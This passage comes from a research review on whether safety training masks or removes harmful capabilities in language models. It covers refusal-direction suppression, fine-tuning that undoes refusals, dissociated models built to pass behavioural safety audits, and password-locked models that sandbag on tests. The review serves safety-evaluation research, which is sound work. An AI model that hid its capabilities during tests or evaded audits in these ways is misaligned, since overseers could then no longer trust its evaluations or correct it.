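where C is a constant that depends on the network. With ε = 0.02, the factor beside C is 0.2. But the probabilities that they measured in two Llama base models rose steeply after the opening and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. That puts ε near 0.5 and the factor near 1, at which point the theorem rules out very little. Lyu and colleagues say as much, and call the measurements evidence for a softer version of their assumption.

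Training a model on refusals whose later sentences are unlikely under the base model could help distinguish the two explanations. Lyu and colleagues' account predicts that the model would keep learning from those sentences, while Bach and colleagues' account predicts that the signal would still fade with position.

Safety training can affect more than the first few words of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in a staged order lowered the probability of harmful text much further into the reply. Averaged over three models, its measure of suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it makes a decision, which spreads the change from the base model over the assessment instead of the first few words.

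"Deep" in this literature means far along in the reply. A model that suppresses harmful text at every position is harder to get around, but its knowledge could be just as intact as that of a model that learned only a five-word refusal.

### Recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes could detect harmfulness from the models' activations, and later training didn't systematically improve detection. This suggests that refusal training doesn't work by teaching models what counts as harmful. Training instead strengthened the process that produces a refusal, which the paper traces to the network's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. In six reasoning models from the Qwen family, harmfulness stayed detectable throughout the written reasoning,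 but the strong push towards refusal came where the final answer began.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) first reported this separation. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. A few tokens later, at the markers before the model's reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The two groupings didn't always match. In a task designed so that the two signals should change the reply in different ways, strengthening one had the opposite effect from strengthening the other, which is evidence that they are distinct causes.

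Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, compared the two directions across the layers of three chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the early layers the cosine between them was about −0.9, so they were nearly opposite. In the deep layers it moved toward zero, until it was hard to distinguish from the cosine between two random directions. *HARC* (2026) also found that the directions diverge in certain layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reported the same structure in five model families.

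Recognising harm and refusing can correspond to independent directions inside a model and still be linked in its behaviour. When Wu and colleagues strengthened the recognition signal on 100 ambiguous prompts, all three models read more of the prompts as harmful. In those cases the Llama model usually went along with the harmful reading and added a warning, but the Mistral and Qwen models refused more than 93 percent of the time.

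*SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some layers to save computation, and finds that a strong internal sign of harm does not guarantee a refusal. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet for some prompts that the probe strongly marked as harmful, a single decision at a later layer determined whether the model refused. Changing that decision left another 170 refusals intact, so the effect was selective.

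Harm also remains detectable in a model's activations after the first few tokens of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the activations there. They showed a clear signal of harm, which grew clearer the further the answer had gone. The model's ordinary output tokens showed it much less clearly. So a model can be well into a harmful answer while its activations still register the harm, because refusal training has not connected that signal to the words the model produces at that point.

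Refusal may also draw on only part of a model's moral knowledge. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this causally in one model, OLMo 3 7B, by exchanging parts of the activations between paired requests. Exchanging more of the model's moral representation changed its moral judgements more, but changed its refusals no more than exchanging a single signal of harm did. A check on four models found one exception, a Llama model whose refusals drew on broader moral content.

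This evidence suggests that training adds refusal to a network that could already sort requests. It is less direct evidence about whether the network can answer them. The Brindle model might have a good signal for questions about the forbidden kettle but no information about how much water the kettle holds. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes a related point about recognition. A change that leaves the harm signal intact but disrupts its use can produce the same refusal rate as one that degrades the signal itself. The paper withdrew its attempt to distinguish these cases with a probe because the probe didn't meet the paper's own standard.

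### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported a single refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. Coalson and Hong confirmed that suppressing one direction was enough to make refusal collapse in four models they checked, and found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened activations along it.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, got a different result in larger models. Winninger suppressed one, three or five directions in four sizes of Qwen 3 and measured how often each model then gave a harmful answer, with another language model as the judge.

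| Model | Unaltered | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion weights | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Other ways of finding a single direction did no better on the two larger models, and suppressing random directions had no effect on them. But size can't fully explain this, since suppressing one direction took the older Qwen 2.5 7B from 1 to 77 percent. Unlike Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 is a family of reasoning models, and Winninger tested hardly any models outside these two families.

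The 14-billion-parameter model resisted even when Winninger suppressed five directions. This doesn't show that the model had lost its harmful knowledge, because the result is equally consistent with a refusal that relies on further directions or on something that isn't a direction. More generally, a score may stay low after an attempt to remove a mask because part of the mask remains.

### Models trained to refuse in several ways

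Coalson and Hong trained models to keep refusing when part of the refusal mechanism fails. They were concerned that refusal in ordinary chat models is "fail-open", meaning that the model complies if one signal is removed. In each round of training, they found a direction that the model's refusals currently depended on, blocked it together with the directions from all earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with ordinary answers. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on the harmless prompts.

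They did this for ten rounds with five chat models of 2 to 14 billion weights. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the finished models gave harmful replies 1.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.1 to 11.1 percent for models with four other defences. Average accuracy on six general tests fell only from about 63.4 to 62.9 percent.

Coalson and Hong suppressed all ten refusal directions at once in Llama 3 8B, and the rate of harmful replies rose from 0 to 1 percent. For comparison, they trained a variant in which each round blocked only the latest direction, so the model could keep relying on the earlier ones. Suppressing that variant's ten directions raised the rate from 0 to 97 percent. Both versions had learned several directions that could cause refusal, but only the main version could refuse without any of them. The last five directions in the main version were hardly active on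 harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse by a route that their method for finding directions can't detect.

This training taught the models to refuse the same sorts of request as before in more ways, and wasn't meant to remove knowledge. Yet even a tester who can suppress ten refusal directions would find it hard to distinguish the resulting models from ones that lack the knowledge. Coalson and Hong didn't test whether the knowledge survived, which would be difficult with refusals this robust.

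### The audit gap

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built "dissociated models", which pass ordinary safety tests but become unsafe after a small internal change. They trained copies of three small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B) to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply when a small fixed signal was added to the activations at one middle layer.

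Tests that only observe a model could not separate a dissociated model from its original. On direct harmful requests the dissociated models were at least as safe, and their answers to harmless questions hardly changed. On jailbreaks, one copy did worse than its original and another did better. A probe trained on the original's activations gave almost identical scores to both. Interventions did separate them:

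- When Jiang and colleagues searched for a small change to the activations that would produce compliance, they found one for 54 to 86 percent of prompts in the dissociated models and for 3 to 48 percent in the originals. Random changes of the same size produced compliance in at most 12 percent.
- When they trained the models on harmful examples, the dissociated models reached 80 percent compliance within 5 training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 on average.
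- When they copied activations from the middle layer of a dissociated Llama model into the original, the original gave harmful replies to 55 percent of prompts, compared with 2 percent when they copied in its own activations.

Jiang and colleagues use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the safety that observation can certify and the vulnerability that an intervention reveals. They offer the dissociated models as proof that this gap is possible, and don't claim that ordinary training produces it. They also tested five released models by pushing them along the harmful direction and in a random direction. Only Qwen 2.5 7B showed a clear difference, complying on 16 of 60 prompts after the harmful push and on 8 after the random one.

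The dissociated models were trained to comply under the internal signal using examples of harmful answers, so some of what they produce may have entered their weights during that training. The experiment shows that a refusing model can have harmful behaviour masked by its refusals, but it doesn't show that refusal training preserves what a model learned in pretraining. The original models are more informative on that point because they didn't go through this compliance training. Their rates under the same search ranged from 3 percent for Gemma to 48 percent for Qwen.

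### Unrelated answers that change with refusal

Suppressing refusal can change more than a model's willingness to give harmful answers. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in three chat models, one Llama and two Gemma, and asked the models to rate the extent to which various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings rose by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for technology such as robots, 2.32 for things in nature such as the ocean, and 1.62 for animals, but only 0.74 for humans. The models also became more inclined to attribute consciousness and a soul to themselves, and to express belief in God.

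Developers may want a chatbot not to claim that it is conscious, but they probably don't mean to train it to doubt that a cheetah has a mind. Kim and colleagues think the effect of the training spread from the claims it targeted to all attributions of mind to non-humans. In one layer of the base version of Llama 3 8B, the safety direction and the direction for attributing minds were nearly independent, at an angle of 97 degrees (a cosine of about −0.12). In the chat version, the angle was 122 degrees (a cosine of about −0.53), so the two directions had become opposed.

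When the researchers suppressed refusal, the models' general knowledge didn't change significantly, and neither did their performance on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone in a story believes or wants. This fits the masking hypothesis, in which training changed what the models were inclined to say but left a related skill in place.

But the refusal direction evidently carries some of the model's opinions as well, so suppressing it does more than stop refusals. The altered models also rated chatbots, technology and nature higher than the average person in a survey of 500 people did. Kim and colleagues didn't give the questionnaire to the base versions, so some of the rise could come from the intervention itself and not from opinions that the training had hidden. The same doubt applies to any answer about the Brindle that a model gives after its refusal direction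 is suppressed, although an accidental change to the activations is far more likely to shift a rating from 4 to 6 than to produce the correct tank size.

### Whether the blocked process is complete

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) comes closest to showing what damage to a capability looks like. The researchers identified and removed weights on which the production of harmful text depended. They then compared the abilities to write harmful answers, refuse, explain why a request is harmful, and detect harm. Writing harmful answers depended on different weights from the other three. The researchers conclude that safety training builds a "refusal gate" without changing the capabilities behind it.

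The researchers' own results give two reasons for caution about the last part. Removing the weights made the models refuse more, even when the prompt only asked them to explain or detect harm. So a model can refuse because it is damaged, as well as when its capabilities are intact. When the researchers fine-tuned the damaged models on harmful examples, harmful answers largely came back, but in some cases they had the structure of a harmful answer without any usable content.

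A separable gate makes masking more likely, since training that adds a gate is less likely to change the knowledge behind it. Compliance rates can't show whether that knowledge is intact, because they don't measure whether answers are correct. Winninger, who counts an attack as successful only if the model both agrees and provides harmful information, calls measurement the main problem of the study, and asks how to score a model that explains how to make a bomb with soap as the main ingredient. That model no longer refuses, but its answer is useless. Refusal training might have damaged the knowledge, pretraining might never have supplied it, or suppressing the refusal might have damaged something else. The 14-billion-parameter model did score lower on a general knowledge test after the intervention, and Winninger couldn't explain why.

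## How much information the restoring examples supply

If a tester fine-tunes the Brindle model on only ten questions and it can then answer two hundred others, the tester may conclude that ten examples can't have taught it a whole manual. Much of the case for the masking hypothesis depends on this reasoning.

### The argument from few examples

The argument has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning on a few examples brings back a rich capability.
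2. A few examples carry too little information to teach that capability.
3. Whatever the examples didn't supply was already in the weights.
4. So most of the capability was in the weights, and refusal training had not removed it.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) provided early evidence that a few examples are enough, finding that fine-tuning on a small number of them could undo much of a model's refusal training. Common, harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. These datasets best support the argument that safety training masks capabilities, because they contain no information about dangerous subjects. If a model fine-tuned on cookery questions then answers a dangerous question correctly, it didn't learn the answer from the fine-tuning. But the paper's finding is about refusals, and doesn't establish whether the answers were correct.

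*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper about capabilities in general rather than refusal, measures the information in examples in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of the model's best performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The results cover several model families and tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning.

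### A calculation with four-option questions

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 25 to 70 percent on a test of 1,000 independent four-option questions, meaning that the answer to one doesn't help with any other. How much information about the answers does the higher score require?

At 25 percent the model is guessing, so it has no information about the right answers. Each answer would be worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits to it. At 70 percent it has some information but is still uncertain. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, each of them gets 10 percent, and the uncertainty that remains is

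$$-0.7 \log_2 0.7 \; - \; 3 \times 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \; \approx \; 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

The difference is about 0.64 bits per question, or some 640 bits for the whole test.

Ten examples in the same format, each a question with the correct letter, hold at most 20 bits about the answers, or 3 percent of the 640 bits the model needs. Ten answers of 150 words would hold 3,000 bits if each word gives the model two bits of new information on average. But the questions are independent, so none of those bits help with questions that the examples don't cover. On such a test, the rise can't have come from information in the examples, however long they are.

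Real questions are seldom independent, and this greatly affects the result. If one rule determines all 1,000 answers and the model has narrowed the rule down to eight candidates, an example that identifies the right one supplies three bits and can raise the score from 25 to 100 percent. So 640 bits is a fair estimate for a list of unrelated facts, such as the tank size and the boiling time, but not for a skill such as long division.

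The information needed also depends on the starting score. If general knowledge of kettles would already get the model to 60 percent, raising its score to 70 percent takes only about 0.25 bits per question, or 250 bits in all. Because refusals lower a score, a refusing model's score before fine-tuning is a poor baseline. Comparing letter probabilities, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, would give a better one.

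### Excess description length

Counting the bits in an example by hand is unreliable, because the count depends on what the model already predicts. A correct answer to which the model already assigns probability 1 supplies no information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this.

It starts from the idea that a model's surprise at an answer is also the length of the shortest code for that answer. An answer to which the model gives probability 1/2 takes one bit to send, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The tester goes through the training examples in order. She records the model's surprise at each answer before training on that example, then trains on it and moves to the next. The total is called the prequential code length. After training, she measures the final model's average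 surprise on new examples from the same source and multiplies it by the number of training examples. The excess description length, or EDL, is the difference:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \, L_{\text{final}}$$

Here p_{i−1} is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples, x_i and y_i are the question and answer in example i, and L_final is the final model's average surprise on new examples.

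Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the starting model. Alice has the questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. She sends him the answers one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, and after each answer both train their copies on it in the same way. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice, and the total length of her messages is the prequential code length. The formula subtracts the length of the messages she would then need to send the same number of new answers. The difference is the information that went into the weights and helps with new questions.

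If the answers are coin tosses, the final model predicts new tosses no better than the starting model, so EDL is about zero however much the model is trained. This case checks that EDL doesn't count memorised answers.

### Toy models of eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues describe two toy models that show how EDL should distinguish eliciting from teaching. In the toy model of eliciting, the model already has several ways of responding, and the examples show which one the tester wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem". If there are eight equally likely ways and each would give a different response, the first example supplies three bits of information. This is enough to identify the right way to respond, so later examples add nothing. EDL stays at three bits as the number of examples grows, so EDL per example falls.

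In the toy model of teaching, the model has to collect separate facts. Suppose the Brindle manual contains 20 facts, each example states one of them at random, and the model is surprised by two bits when it meets a new fact and not at all when it meets one again. After n examples, each fact has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of not having come up, so the expected EDL is

$$40\,(1 - 0.95^{n}) \; - \; 2n \times 0.95^{n}$$

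The table compares this with the case of eight known ways of responding.

| Training examples | EDL per example, collecting 20 facts | EDL per example, choosing among 8 known responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 36 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

When the model is learning facts, EDL per example rises until the model has seen most of them and then falls, but when it is choosing among things it can already do, EDL per example falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion.

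They also state that a model can't gain more information from its training data than the data contain, a limit that the argument from few examples needs. The limit applies to single examples too. Donoway and colleagues write that one yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty, but it can do so only when the model had assigned that label a low probability. If seven of eight equally likely hypotheses predict "no", a "yes" rules out those seven and provides three bits. Averaged over both possible answers, though, the label provides only about half a bit, and no yes-or-no label can average more than one.

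### Applying the measure to a refusing model

The toy models do not include refusals. A refusing model gives very little probability to the opening words of a direct answer. If that probability is one in a million, the opening words of the first example account for about 20 bits, none of them about kettles. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar effect when a model has to learn an answer format, because it learns the format quickly and this can hide its slower learning of the task. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. For the Brindle, the tester would score only the words that state the tank size.

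The prequential code starts with the refusing model's surprise before retraining, so it provides evidence before any weights change. If the refusing model gives "1.5 litres" a high probability after "The Brindle's tank holds", the fact is still available in the weights after refusal training. If it gives every plausible size the same probability and becomes accurate only after training on examples that state the size, the examples taught it the size. The prompt itself reveals that the kettle has a tank, but not how much it holds. The method works better for exact figures than for procedures, because each step of a procedure hints at the next.

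EDL is also an average over the test questions. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that saves two bits on 1 percent of the questions improves the average by only 0.02 bits. Teaching the model a dangerous procedure that few questions involve would therefore barely change EDL. A tester who cares about one procedure needs a test made up mainly of questions about it.

EDL also depends on the training method, since a different algorithm or learning rate can extract a different amount of information from the same data. It covers only supervised fine-tuning, and it measures how much the predictions improve, not how the model makes them. Training that damages a model can push EDL below zero.

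### How few weights need to change

Researchers can also limit the number of weights that training can change, instead of limiting the examples. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) did this with weights chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent of the gap. As the number of trained weights increased, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

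A 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 bits, so ten weights can store at most 320 bits of what was learned in training, half of what the four-option test required. A hundred weights could store 3,200 bits, which would be enough in principle, though in practice weights rarely hold close to their maximum. So when training ten weights closes a large part of the gap on a test of unrelated facts, most of those facts must have been elsewhere in the network.

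This experiment compared a pretrained model with a fine-tuned one, and nobody had trained the pretrained model to hide anything. The results are good evidence that pretraining leaves abilities in the weights that a very small change can bring out. They don't show that those abilities survive refusal training. A very small change might also repair an ability that refusal training had slightly damaged.

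### Training with random rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, went further and gave out rewards at random, so the training signal contained no information about the right answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. Earlier researchers had found that models sometimes improve even with random rewards.

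They prove that such a reward carries no information about which solutions are correct, provided it is independent of the problem, the solution and the earlier training. The proof supposes that the answer key is replaced and the training is repeated with the same random draws. Because the training never uses the key, every update is the same. Any improvement must come from the starting weights, the text of the problems, or luck.

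Most of the experiments used saved copies of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its training. The test was a set of newly generated arithmetic word problems, and each run lasted 500 updates. Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, the model hardly improved with either kind of reward. They call this stage dormant.
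- At the end of pretraining it was "receptive". Correct rewards raised its score from 2.5 percent by an average of 79.5 percentage points, while random rewards added 4.3.
- Soon after the developers switched to more curated, task-focused text, it became "autodidactic". Random rewards raised its score from 13.5 percent by an average of 26.8 points.

The average gain in the last stage came mostly from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59 and 77.5 percent. The average effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve saved copies from this part of training, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three of them.

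In another experiment, Mao and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the responses the model happened to produce. They trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the switch, on the same solutions and random rewards. With solutions written by the earlier copy, the later copy reached 80 percent in its best run, while the earlier copy never finished above 9.5 percent. The average gains were much smaller, at 4.5 points for the later copy and 0.6 for the earlier one. Since both copies had the same training signal, the difference must lie in their weights.

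The best runs exaggerate what random rewards usually achieve. But picking the best of 16 runs supplies at most four bits of information about the answers. A run that goes from 13.5 to 80 percent is therefore strong evidence that the starting weights already held most of what the model needed, even if few runs get that far.

The text of the prompts also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, a copy that started at 20.5 percent reached up to 68.5 percent. When they made the whole prompt random, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The instruction contained no sums, but it indicated what sort of task to attempt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only to choose its words better, without understanding arithmetic any better. That would support the masking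 hypothesis, since a change in how the model chooses words wouldn't change what it knows.

### What zero information doesn't show

The arithmetic results also expose a weakness in the argument from few examples. The question "23 + 34" already fixes its answer, so a model that can't solve it lacks a way to compute the answer, not information in the sense that the bit calculation measures. Training could give it a way to do so without telling it any answers. Mao and colleagues accept this, and say the experiment measures "reachability", which is how far training can take a model from where it is now, rather than what the model can already do.

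Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the Brindle's tank size can't be worked out from the question. If random rewards made a model state the right size, that size could only have come from the weights or a lucky guess, so random rewards would test knowledge of facts more cleanly than they test arithmetic. But the method might not work on a model that refuses every question, because random rewards could only make refusals more or less probable. Mao and colleagues left out copies that had been through post-training, so they have no results on refusing models.

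### Close to a capability, or in possession of it

Restoring a capability with few examples shows that most of the information it needs was already in the weights. It is weaker evidence that the capability itself was there.

A single wrong character can make a 1,000-character computer program crash. Repairing it takes about 17 bits of information, with about 10 to identify the wrong character and about 7 to choose its replacement from roughly 100 symbols. Nearly all of the program was there before the repair, but it could not do its job. Refusal training might break a capability in the same way, through a small change to weights it depends on. A few examples could then repair the capability, and a tester would see the same result as if they had lifted a mask. By Lewis's requirement that a causal basis be complete, the model lacked the capability until the repair.

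This possibility is more plausible for a long procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the result, than for a list of facts, where damage to one doesn't affect the others. The examples are also somewhat unlikely to repair damage to knowledge they don't cover. If harmless examples restore correct answers on a subject they never cover, either the model's knowledge of that subject was undamaged, or the damage was in a part of the network that many subjects share.

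A model may also learn quickly because it knows something related. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a related skill first, such as multiplication written with an operator, cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. Training on the later task then showed the pattern expected when a capability is elicited rather than taught. They take this as evidence that EDL detects whether a capability is present. It is also evidence that the pattern can appear in a model that has never practised the task, if it has learned a closely related skill.

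For example, suppose the Brindle is one of eight existing kettles sold under a new name. A model that has read all eight manuals but has never seen the name "Brindle" needs only three bits of information to learn which kettle it is, and can then answer every question about it. Before that, the model knew the kettle's tank size but couldn't have connected it with the name. A tester would say the model lacked the capability if it was defined as answering questions about the Brindle, but had it if it was defined as describing that kettle under any name.

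To distinguish fast learning from recovery, a researcher can ask the model about facts left out of the examples, or give the same examples to a model that never learned the material.

Harding and Sharadin give a more general reason why the number of examples can't settle the matter by itself. In their view, fine-tuning an existing model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. If so, no number of examples marks the point where eliciting ends and teaching begins. They think fine-tuning can still give indirect evidence about the original model if it took very little computation compared with the original training.

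### Fine-tuning cost as a measure of difficulty

Harding and Sharadin also suggest that the computation needed to elicit a capability might measure how difficult it is to elicit. Testers could then report a degree of difficulty, not just whether the capability is present. The models trained on filtered text still resisted after training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, whereas ten examples of 200 tokens each total 2,000 tokens, or 1/150,000 of that amount. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks differ, but the difference is large enough that the two results probably reflect different kinds of learning.

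Restoring a capability takes computation, examples and information, however, and it can require little of one and a lot of another. Random rewards gave OLMo 2 no information about the answers, but the training took 500 updates. A safe's twelve-digit combination is only about 40 bits of information, but someone who doesn't have it would need 500 billion guesses on average. Fine-tuning usually takes little computation because the algorithm doesn't guess. It uses the examples to calculate which way to adjust each weight, so anyone with a few suitable examples has most of the information needed.

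If restoring a capability takes correct answers on the dangerous subject, only people who already know some of those answers can write the examples, and the restored model's answers may come partly from them. If harmless text is enough, anyone can write the examples, and they can't have supplied the answers. Two models could need the same number of training steps but different kinds of examples, so testers who report how much training was needed should also say what the examples contained and how many there were.

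The number of examples needed to restore a capability doesn't show whether safety training removed it or left it intact. A developer could make refusals harder to train away without changing the knowledge behind them, and restoring the capability would then take more examples.

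## Comparison with models whose capabilities are known

Suppose the tester fine-tunes the refusing Brindle model on ten questions from the manual, and its score on 200 other questions rises to 70 percent. That figure means little by itself, because the ignorant model might have reached 65 percent after the same training. Besides the ignorant model, the tester needs an intact one, which read the manual and never learned to refuse. She fine-tunes all three on the same examples and calculates

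$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{refusing model's score} - \text{ignorant model's score}}{\text{intact model's score} - \text{ignorant model's score}}$$

If the ignorant model reaches 30 percent, the refusing model 70 and the intact model 80, the refusing model has recovered 40 of 50 points, or 80 percent of the gap. If the ignorant model instead reaches 65, the refusing model has recovered only 5 of 15 points, or a third.

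Released models are hard to use as controls because nobody can be sure what their weights encode. Researchers have therefore built models in which they know beforehand whether a capability is present.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid capabilities. They fine-tuned a capable model to copy strong answers when the prompt contained a password and the answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiment, for example, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion when the password was missing. The researchers can enter the password, which contains no hint about programming, and confirm that the model still has the skill.

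They distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A model doesn't possess a capability just because fine-tuning could easily add it, but for these models the password shows, without fine-tuning, that they possess the capability.

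Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or working through a maths problem, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter is less informative than a whole answer and easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one domain usually unlocked others too, sometimes even when each domain had its own password. The model seems to have learned a general habit of answering badly, which fine-tuning on a few good answers could undo.

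Recovery failed or stopped short in several cases:

- In a task that involved explaining faults in code, the model couldn't imitate the demonstrations well, and its score stayed well below the level it reached with the password, however many it saw. Demonstrations in the style it had learned to produce with the password closed the gap.
- Demonstrations by a mediocre model, which were often wrong, lifted the locked model above that mediocre model but not to its own hidden level.
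- Without demonstrations, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers. This worked when its visible attempts were sometimes right. On maths the locked model imitated a very weak one and so rarely found a good solution that the training had little to reward.

Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a capability that a model certainly has. If a tester fails to restore a refusing model's capability, she can't conclude that refusal training removed it until she has shown that the same method works on a comparable locked model.

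A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks of 18 million weights on a toy task, applying sequences of simple functions to digits. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards, but the amount was still small. Refusal training also comes after pretraining, so locks added afterwards are the closer analogy.

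The analogy between locked models and models that refuse has limits. A lock depends on one simple condition, whereas a model may refuse for many reasons. In most of the tasks, the locked model had learned its hidden skill from recent training on the same task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. A locked model also attempts the task and does it badly, while a refusing model declines.

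### When fine-tuning gives back more than the lock hid

Researchers still use password locks. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 locked versions of three chat models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies five ways of inducing underperformance and records an honest score, a suppressed score and the gap between them for each.

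The most instructive follow-up, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), also included models that were not concealing capabilities. It set two teams against each other in a contest over sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during a test. One team trained five models. Some were locked with a password, and had to score at least ten percentage points higher with it on at least one test. The others were harmless decoys with odd habits. The second team had to identify the locked models. It classified one of the five correctly using prompts and probes, and two after it was allowed to fine-tune the models.

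The second team fine-tuned each model on one correct demonstration of the task and kept the version that scored highest during training. Later analysis showed that this recovered the full hidden performance of every locked model. But the decoys sometimes improved too. One gained ten points on graduate-level science questions, and an ordinary reference model gained ten points on a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 percent because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

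Demonstrations could also raise a locked model's score by more than its password did. On a set of computer security exercises, the password raised the score of one locked model, Oak, by 13 points, but a single demonstration raised it by about 35. Nearly two-thirds of that larger gain therefore can't have come from lifting the lock. Some of it may come from keeping the best checkpoint from training, and the rest looks like the ordinary improvement that a demonstration can give any model. A refusing model has no password, so a tester could not separate these gains from the effect of lifting the lock.

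Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden performance didn't return, and scores on most tests dropped. Earlier researchers had unlocked models this way, though often with examples much closer to the test. The result shows that a model can stop refusing but keep a separate habit of answering badly, so its wrong answers don't prove that the knowledge is gone.

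Nor does fine-tuning always beat prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares ways of eliciting hidden capabilities in versions of Mistral, an open model. Some had a password lock. In others, training had also scrambled the activations that the model produces on the hidden subject, a method called circuit breaking. These are the scores for the base version:

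| How the capability was hidden | Five worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | Fine-tuning all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Circuit breaking | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |

On the password-locked model, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning, but on the circuit-broken model it worked far worse. Fine-tuning results on the password-locked model also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 to 17 points. A tester who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated the capabilities of one of the two models.

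### Models that never read the material

The other extreme is a model that never had the capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on text without material related to biological threats. These include the filtered models that withstood 300 million tokens of later training. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to let some flagged documents back into the last phase of training.

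The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 46 percent on the original four-option test, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on that version and showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

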